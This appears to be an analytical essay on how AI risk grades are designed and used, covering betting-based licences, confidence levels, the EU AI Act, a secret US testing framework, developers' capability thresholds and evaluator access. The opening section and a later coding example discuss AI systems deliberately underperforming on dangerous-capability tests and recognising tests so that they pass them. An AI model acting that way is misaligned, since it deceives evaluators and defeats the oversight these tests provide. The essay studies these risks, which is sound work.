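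A system can deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous capabilities. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, show that underperforming can be the best policy for a system that gains from being released and would be withdrawn if it scored too high. They propose a statistical test that looks for signs of deliberate underperformance in the sequence of scores.

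A high score on a test for a dangerous capability shows that a system has the capability, but a low score doesn't show that the system lacks it. Suppose 20% of systems are dangerous, half of these conceal the capability, and the test makes no other errors. Every system the test flags is dangerous, but so are 11% of those it clears. Dividing the cleared systems into finer grades by score would not help identify the dangerous ones.

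Views differ on how serious the problem will become. Kovařík and colleagues discuss the optimistic view that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or to detect deception by examining a system's internal workings. The opposite view is that testing is bound to fail for far more capable systems and that work on better tests creates a false sense of safety. They find the evidence for either view inconclusive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, lists as a limitation that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

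### Bets in place of verdicts

The developer usually knows more about its system than a test can show. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose to use this knowledge by making developers bet on their own compliance. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn given its test results. The regulator offers only licences with which a developer whose system falls short of the standard would not recover the fee on average. A developer with a compliant system must be able to find at least one licence that makes a profit on average.

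Suppose a regulator charges 20 per test for an all-or-nothing licence worth 100 to a developer that passes, and the test's errors are normally distributed. The regulator sets the pass line 0.84 standard deviations above its standard, so a system exactly at the standard passes 20% of the time and breaks even on average. Better systems make a profit on average, and worse ones make a loss. A system half a standard deviation below the standard passes 9% of the time and loses 11 on average. Retesting doesn't help, because each attempt costs another 20. A developer that knows its own system will therefore enter only if the system meets the standard, even though the test often gives the wrong result.

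Singh and colleagues also let a bet grow as evidence accumulates. Let τ be the required share of safe answers, and let h be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. After n answers, a developer that paid the fee C may earn

$$\min\left\{C\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(h_i-\tau)\bigr),\;R\right\},$$

where R is a cap on earnings and λ_i is how boldly the developer chooses to bet on answer i. With a standard of 90% and λ fixed at 0.5, each safe answer raises the licence's value by 5% and each unsafe one lowers it by 45%. If the cap is ten times the fee, a developer whose system gives 95% safe answers can expect about 5.9 times its fee after 100 answers. One at exactly 90% can expect 0.88 times its fee, and one at 85% less than 0.08.

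In one experiment, two classifiers labelled pictures of birds as landbirds or waterbirds, and the compliant classifier relied less on the background than the other did. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant classifier's licence reached the cap, while the other's never repaid the fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can use such bets to attract every compliant developer and deter all others exactly when the non-compliant distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that mixing two non-compliant systems never produces a compliant one. Without it, a developer could meet the standard by answering some requests with one non-compliant system and the rest with another.

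Checklists often violate this condition. In an earlier example, a system was acceptable only if both risks were below 0.8. A system with risks of 0.9 and 0.5 fails, as does one with risks of 0.5 and 0.9. But if each risk is the rate of harmful answers on one kind of request, choosing between the two systems at random for each request gives risks of 0.7 and 0.7, which passes. The regulator can ban all such mixtures, but that would also exclude an honest developer whose single system has risks of 0.7 and 0.7. Or it can limit a weighted average of the two risks, which always meets the condition but lets a low risk offset a high one.

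Singh and colleagues treat mixing as evasion because neither underlying system has improved. Mixing is not obviously evasion, though, when users face only the combined service and its rates of harm are actually lower. The term fits better if people can find out which system is answering and exploit the weaker one.

Bets also shift risk to developers. In the example with a 90% standard, a developer whose system is at 95% has a 13% chance of getting back less than its fee. A large company can absorb that loss more easily than a small one. The scheme assumes that developers care only about average profit and know how their systems will perform. It also fails if a system behaves better in tests than in use, because the developer then wins the bet with a dangerous product.

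### Low risk, weak evidence

A regulator that keeps grades has to decide whether to say how sure it is of them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's August report raised its grade for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The grade for automated research and development stayed at "low" and so did not show a loss of confidence, but according to the post, Anthropic held it with noticeably less conviction, partly because the company's best task-based tests had become saturated.

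Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the first of these grades for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

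METR therefore accepted the grade but did not accept that the evidence justified it. How long the grade remains valid depends on why risk is low. If risk is low because models are not yet capable enough to do great harm, the next model could change the grade even if its alignment and the company's safeguards are as good as before. A gain in capability would matter less if the grade rested on strong evidence of alignment.

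The second grade raised a similar difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), included its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of such an assessment have to rely on the evaluator's judgment of how strong the evidence is.

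In theory, a deployer that acts only on expected risk doesn't need a separate statement of confidence, because the expected risk already reflects the strength of the evidence. In the uniform example, a system that answers nine out of ten questions safely has an expected safety of 83%, compared with 90% for one that answers 900 out of 1,000 safely. A separate statement of confidence becomes useful when the deployer can do something about its uncertainty.

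Suppose releasing a safe system earns 1, releasing a dangerous one loses 4, and a deployer can pay 0.1 for a further test. Two equally common kinds of system each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. The first kind has had little testing, and a further test would show whether a system is dangerous. The second has already had every useful test, so another would reveal nothing. If both kinds get the same grade, the deployer does best to test them all and earns 0.6 on average. If the grade also shows which systems have had little testing, the deployer tests only those and earns 0.65.

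"Low risk, strong evidence" and "low risk, weak evidence" should be separate grades here under the rule of one grade per decision, because they lead to different actions. Adding two levels of confidence to three grades creates six possible announcements, but the regulator has to define only one more cutoff, between strong and weak evidence. The regulator could also let grades based on weak evidence expire sooner, or require developers to monitor those systems more closely.

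The regulator should base the confidence level on how much it has learned, including whether it saw all the test results and whether the system could have recognised the tests. A narrow margin of error is not enough. In the coding example, a misaligned system that always recognises a test passes all 1,000, and the usual statistical formula puts its rate of insecure code below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

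## How AI systems are graded in practice, and what this says about the dispute

Governments, AI developers and private groups already grade AI, mostly with two to five grades. Some of these grades carry legal duties, some guide only the developer that assigns them, and others have no fixed consequences. They also apply to different things, from a single use of AI to a whole company.

### Official and private grades

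The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and treats other uses, such as ranking job applicants, as high-risk. It requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated images, and imposes no special duties on most other systems. The same language model can therefore be high-risk in a recruitment tool but not in a recipe app.

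The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The system either conforms and gets a CE mark, or it does not. The provider usually does the assessment itself, but independent bodies assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

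The Act puts general-purpose models with what it calls systemic risk in a separate class. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but the amount of computation used in training is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

The American scheme is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal agencies assess the cyber capabilities of AI models with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. Participation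 is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any licence requirement for new models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade their own models against *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis than before on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also builds models, places models in a green, yellow or red zone for each of several dangers.

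Two private schemes are meant for the public. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmark, which grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by how often they respond unsafely to prompts about twelve hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives letter grades to companies in its AI Safety Index. A company's grade covers its governance and openness as well as its models, so a deployer can't use it to choose between two models from the same company.

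| Scheme | Status | Outcomes | What it grades | Boundaries public? | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses | Official | 4 classes; high-risk systems conform or not | Intended use | Yes | Providers and deployers stop, assess, disclose or do nothing special |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Official | 2 | Capability, presumed from training compute | Yes | Developers evaluate the model, reduce risks and report incidents |
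| US framework | Official, voluntary | 2 | Cyber capability | No | Developers give the government early access |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Developer's own | 3 for chemical and biological weapons | Those weapons, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes, in words | Anthropic adds safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Developer's own | 3 per danger | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes, in words | OpenAI adds safeguards before release or, at the top level, during development |
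| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Developer's own | 2 or 3 per danger | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes, in words | Google DeepMind tightens security and reviews the case for release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025 version) | Institute's own | 3 per danger | 7 dangers | Yes | Developers deploy normally, deploy with controls or suspend work |
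| AILuminate (version 1.0) | Private | 5 | 12 hazards, and an overall grade | Yes, in numbers | Buyers decide for themselves |
| AI Safety Index (December 2025 edition) | Private, for companies | A to F, with pluses and minuses | 6 areas of conduct, and an overall grade | Criteria, but not exact lines | Readers decide for themselves |

### Secret rules and secret results

The US framework discloses much less than the other schemes. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would get the details. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objects that outsiders will not know which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, who gets early access or what the evaluators found. Protect Democracy, which published *Uncovering the Trump administration's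 secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued on 1 September for the framework, its legal basis and the list of participants. The Information reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration later withheld key documents.

Test results have become harder to get as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, had published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He accepted that advanced AI raises serious security concerns, but asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", because the findings help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe systems.

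Deployers lose much less information when a regulator hides its grading rule than when it hides the grades. Suppose risk is uniform between 0 and 1, and the regulator passes every system below a line and fails the rest. Deployers don't know where the line is, but they think it is equally likely to be at 0.3 or 0.7. The two grades then remove 53% of their uncertainty about risk, compared with 63% if they knew the line. If the regulator keeps the grades secret, deployers learn nothing from the tests, however good they are.

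Keeping the line secret can still make a grade useless for a particular decision. If the line is at 0.3, a passing system has an expected risk of 0.15, and a deployer that accepts a risk of up to 0.2 should adopt it. If the deployer doesn't know the line, it estimates the expected risk at 0.29 and rejects the system.

Leitner and Williams's bank model only partly supports the White House. In the model, secrecy discouraged banks from buying assets they knew to be bad, but this benefit depends on hiding the rule from those who might exploit it. The classified cyber tests may meet this condition, because developers can't easily train a model on questions they have never seen. However, the participating companies know the framework, which is hidden mainly from deployers, researchers and rival developers. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview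 largely left out open-source developers.

Outsiders also can't check whether the government follows its own rule, so they have little reason to treat it as committed to that rule. Londoño warns that people may attribute an approval or refusal to political favour. *AP sources*, a November report on PBS News' website (2026), adds to this concern. According to the report, officials at the testing centre (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence on NIST's website) were asked to report informally to a White House office.

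The government's responses are more varied than the two grades in the order. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government effectively took Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on stronger security before they returned. The order does not attach such a consequence to the "covered" grade, so a developer that knew its model would be covered would still not know whether to expect a month of testing or removal from the market.

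### Responses and dimensions

The EU's classes of use fit the rule of one grade per decision well, because the law attaches a different set of duties to each class. A fifth class with the same duties as one of the four would not change what providers must do. But people also have to make decisions other than compliance. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems, both with CE marks, can't tell from the marks which is safer.

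The developers' schemes grade each danger separately, using only a few levels. OpenAI grades three dangers at three levels each, which allows 27 profiles but requires the company to define only six thresholds. Separate grades make sense because a filter for questions about pathogens does little to stop a cyberattack, so a model rated "High" for one danger needs different safeguards from a model rated "High" for the other.

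In the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 tests, no model reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. A single grade based on each model's worst zone would have hidden this difference. Most models would have been rated yellow, and a deployer worried about cyberattacks would have seen a warning about a different danger.

The US framework has the opposite weakness because it tests only cyber capability. A model could be exceptionally good at helping people make biological weapons and still not be "covered". Adding a second two-way grade, for biology, would help with this, but dividing covered models into five cyber grades would not.

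AILuminate and the AI Safety Index have no fixed set of responses to their grades, so the rule of one grade per decision does not limit them to a few grades. A toy maker and a law firm may both buy chatbots but worry about different hazards, so AILuminate helps them by grading each hazard as well as the whole system. The AI Safety Index likewise grades companies both overall and by area. In its December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was C+, but no company scored above D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The overall grade would have misled a reader who cared mainly about those plans.

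### Anthropic's three grades for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic knowledge to make or obtain weapons of known kinds. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a CB-2 model as one that would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. A model can therefore be below CB-1, between the thresholds, or at CB-2.

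Anthropic's leading models spent most of 2026 in the middle grade:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Probably CB-1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | CB-1, not CB-2, with more doubt than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | CB-1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Not CB-2 |

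The grade stayed the same from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, so a reader who saw only the grade would not have known that Anthropic had become less sure of it. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The threshold also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. ConductAtlas traces it to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which was published on 28 May, after the verdict on Mythos Preview and before the one on Mythos 5.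 If the new wording is stricter, a model that would have left the middle grade under the old wording could stay in it. Even if the new wording is equally strict, outsiders have to take that on trust, and commitment to a fixed rule is supposed to remove this kind of doubt.

Anthropic's safeguards have varied more than its grades. Fable 5 kept the same grade when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

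The response also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. CB-1 and CB-2 therefore describe what the underlying model can do, and a university can't tell from them how risky it would be to give its students Fable, which depends on how well the safeguards work.

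gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* points to a further mismatch. Anthropic introduced protective measures against both known and new weapons for Mythos 5, even though it had judged that the model did not reach CB-2. If a company takes the same measures on either side of a line, the line makes no difference to those measures, and for that purpose the two grades could be merged.

The caution is easy to justify. Suppose safeguards would reduce the value of research by 1 unit, an unprotected CB-2 model would cause an expected loss of 50 units, and the safeguards would prevent all of that loss. Safeguards are then worth using whenever the chance that the model has reached CB-2 exceeds 2%. Evaluators may give a verdict of "not CB-2" merely because they think the model is more likely to be below the threshold than above it, so the chance could still be higher than 2%.

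An extra grade could help outsiders who must decide without seeing the evidence. Suppose ten models are rated "not CB-2". Eight have a 1% chance of having reached the threshold, and two have a 20% chance. A government that sees only the verdict puts the chance at 4.8% for each model and requires safeguards for all ten, at a total cost of 10. If a warning grade marked the two doubtful models, the government would require safeguards only for those. The total cost would fall to 6, with 2 for the safeguards and 4 for the remaining risk from the other eight. gentic.news recommends intermediate warning levels because the difficulty of proving a dangerous capability biases verdicts towards "not crossed".

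The warning grade is useful only if evaluators can tell doubtful cases from clear ones. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's decision rested mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Tests with human experts are closer to the real danger, but they are slow and usually small. If 20 sessions all failed to produce a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a team making five independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

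In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened. A warning grade would not fix this, because a model could skip that grade.

It is also unclear how firmly any grade binds the company. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, describes Anthropic as having only "soft committed" to particular responses when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic tests the model and assigns the grade, but unlike the regulator in the theory, it also chooses the response. It doesn't need the grade to learn about its own model, so the grade is mainly for outsiders, and a promise about safeguards may matter more to them than the label.

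### How developers respond to the schemes

A developer's reason to influence a grade depends on the grade's consequences. A company that grades its own models has a reason to find them below a threshold, since crossing it may require costly safeguards or a delay. A company graded on AILuminate wants its chatbot to look as safe as possible. A developer near the EU's compute threshold might train with slightly fewer operations to avoid the presumption of systemic risk, but this would make the model less dangerous only if the omitted training would have added dangerous capabilities.

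Companies can raise their AI Safety Index grades by publishing more about their policies. Some of this would be real improvement, since the index is meant partly to encourage openness. A published plan for controlling future systems is harder to assess, because it takes little effort to write and nobody can yet tell whether the company will follow it.

AILuminate keeps the prompts for its official test hidden, so developers can't train on them directly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, studied this kind of secrecy in a simulation with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model had six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety, and each benchmark weighted them differently. On average, the benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did. Developers learned which investments raised their scores fastest, so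 they drifted away from what customers needed.

The simulation measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to that benchmark. Switching from public to private test questions narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities earned more credit under the hidden weights. Hiding the questions stops developers from preparing for them, but developers still have a reason to build the wrong product if the test rewards the wrong abilities.

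Dave and colleagues present this as a source of hypotheses, and the gap comes partly from their assumptions. The mechanism is still relevant to grades with several dimensions. If a regulator combines five risks into one grade, the weights determine which risk reduction is the cheapest way for a developer to reach the next grade. A developer can't make up for poor biological safeguards with better cyber ones if each risk has its own grade.

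### How much the tests can measure

AILuminate's grades for single hazards give buyers more of the information they need than its overall grade does, but they are much noisier because each rests on fewer prompts. In version 1.0, a system can be rated Very Good only if it gives unsafe responses less than half as often as a reference system. Suppose this puts the cutoff at 1%, and a system's true rate is 0.8%. On a test of 12,000 prompts, the system would miss the cutoff by chance less than 1% of the time. If those prompts cover twelve hazards equally, and the system has the same rate for each, it would miss the cutoff on any given hazard about 28% of the time.

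The meaning of a grade can also change over time when systems are graded against a reference system. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system, an unchanged chatbot could fall from Very Good to Good. Updating the reference keeps systems spread over the scale as the technology improves, but a buyer with a fixed limit on unsafe responses would do better with the measured rate.

Tests for dangerous capabilities depend heavily on what evaluators can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They distinguish three levels of access:

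- With *black-box* access, evaluators can query the model and read its answers, but get minimal information about it.
- With *grey-box* access, they can also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information.
- With *white-box* access, they can examine and retrain the model, and get comprehensive information.

More access helps evaluators find capabilities that ordinary questions would miss. It can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators with more time and context can repeat tests and interpret the results better. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. White-box access may be appropriate when the decision to release a model depends on the result, which is when a grade matters most.

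They argue that these levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code does not define "appropriate" concretely. Two developers could therefore both follow the code and report the same grade, even if one grade was based on a few days of questions and answers and the other on weeks of work on the model's internals.

### Publishing the evidence

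A developer that thinks three grades are too few can publish the evidence next to the grade instead of inventing a fourth. *System cards* describe the tests on a new model and their results. Anthropic also issues regular risk reports on its whole range of models. The one that featured Claude Opus 4.6 had separate chapters for different threats, with sections on Anthropic's safeguards and overall assessment. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. AI developers took the idea from industries such as nuclear power.

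In the theory, a full report is a grading rule with unlimited grades. It removes the coarseness loss for deployers who read it, and other deployers can still use the short grade. Unlike a long list of scores, a safety case shows which facts the grade depends on. If a model is safe because of a filter, for example, readers know that removing the filter would change the grade.

Whether a developer wants to publish this much depends on its aims. In the earlier example where a broad pass grade doubled adoption, publishing each system's exact risk beside the grade would undo all of that gain. Any sender that gains from a broad grade, whether a company seeking customers or a regulator seeking adoption, therefore has a reason to leave detail out of the accompanying report.

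There are also good reasons to withhold some evidence. An account of exactly which steps a model can perform in making a pathogen could guide someone who wanted to misuse it. Publishing test questions lets developers train on them, and Charnock and colleagues note that detailed information about a model can help competitors copy it or attackers get around its safeguards. Even a grade can be sensitive, since criminals could learn from a public list of covered models which ones are most useful for cyberattacks. This concern is weaker when developers advertise the same fact, as Anthropic did when it described Mythos 5 as its most capable model on cyber tasks.

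These reasons rarely justify secrecy about a whole scheme. Londoño accepts that some details of the US evaluations must stay classified, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria. The government could publish the rule in general terms and the result for each model while keeping the test questions secret. In the example with an unknown line, this would restore everything deployers lost without helping a developer prepare for particular questions.

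Companies can still show a few outsiders evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use, such as reading rooms at the company's offices, temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and legal agreements. Evaluators can also run some tests on a model's internals through a controlled interface without getting a copy of the model. These measures take staff time, and some of the technical tools are not yet efficient enough for very large models.

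The public then has to rely on the evaluators' judgment, as it did when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator can make its verdict easier to trust by also publishing its level of access and the length of the test. "Not CB-2, after three weeks with white-box access" reveals nothing that would help an attacker, and it gives a deployer much more reason for confidence than the same verdict after four days of black-box questions.
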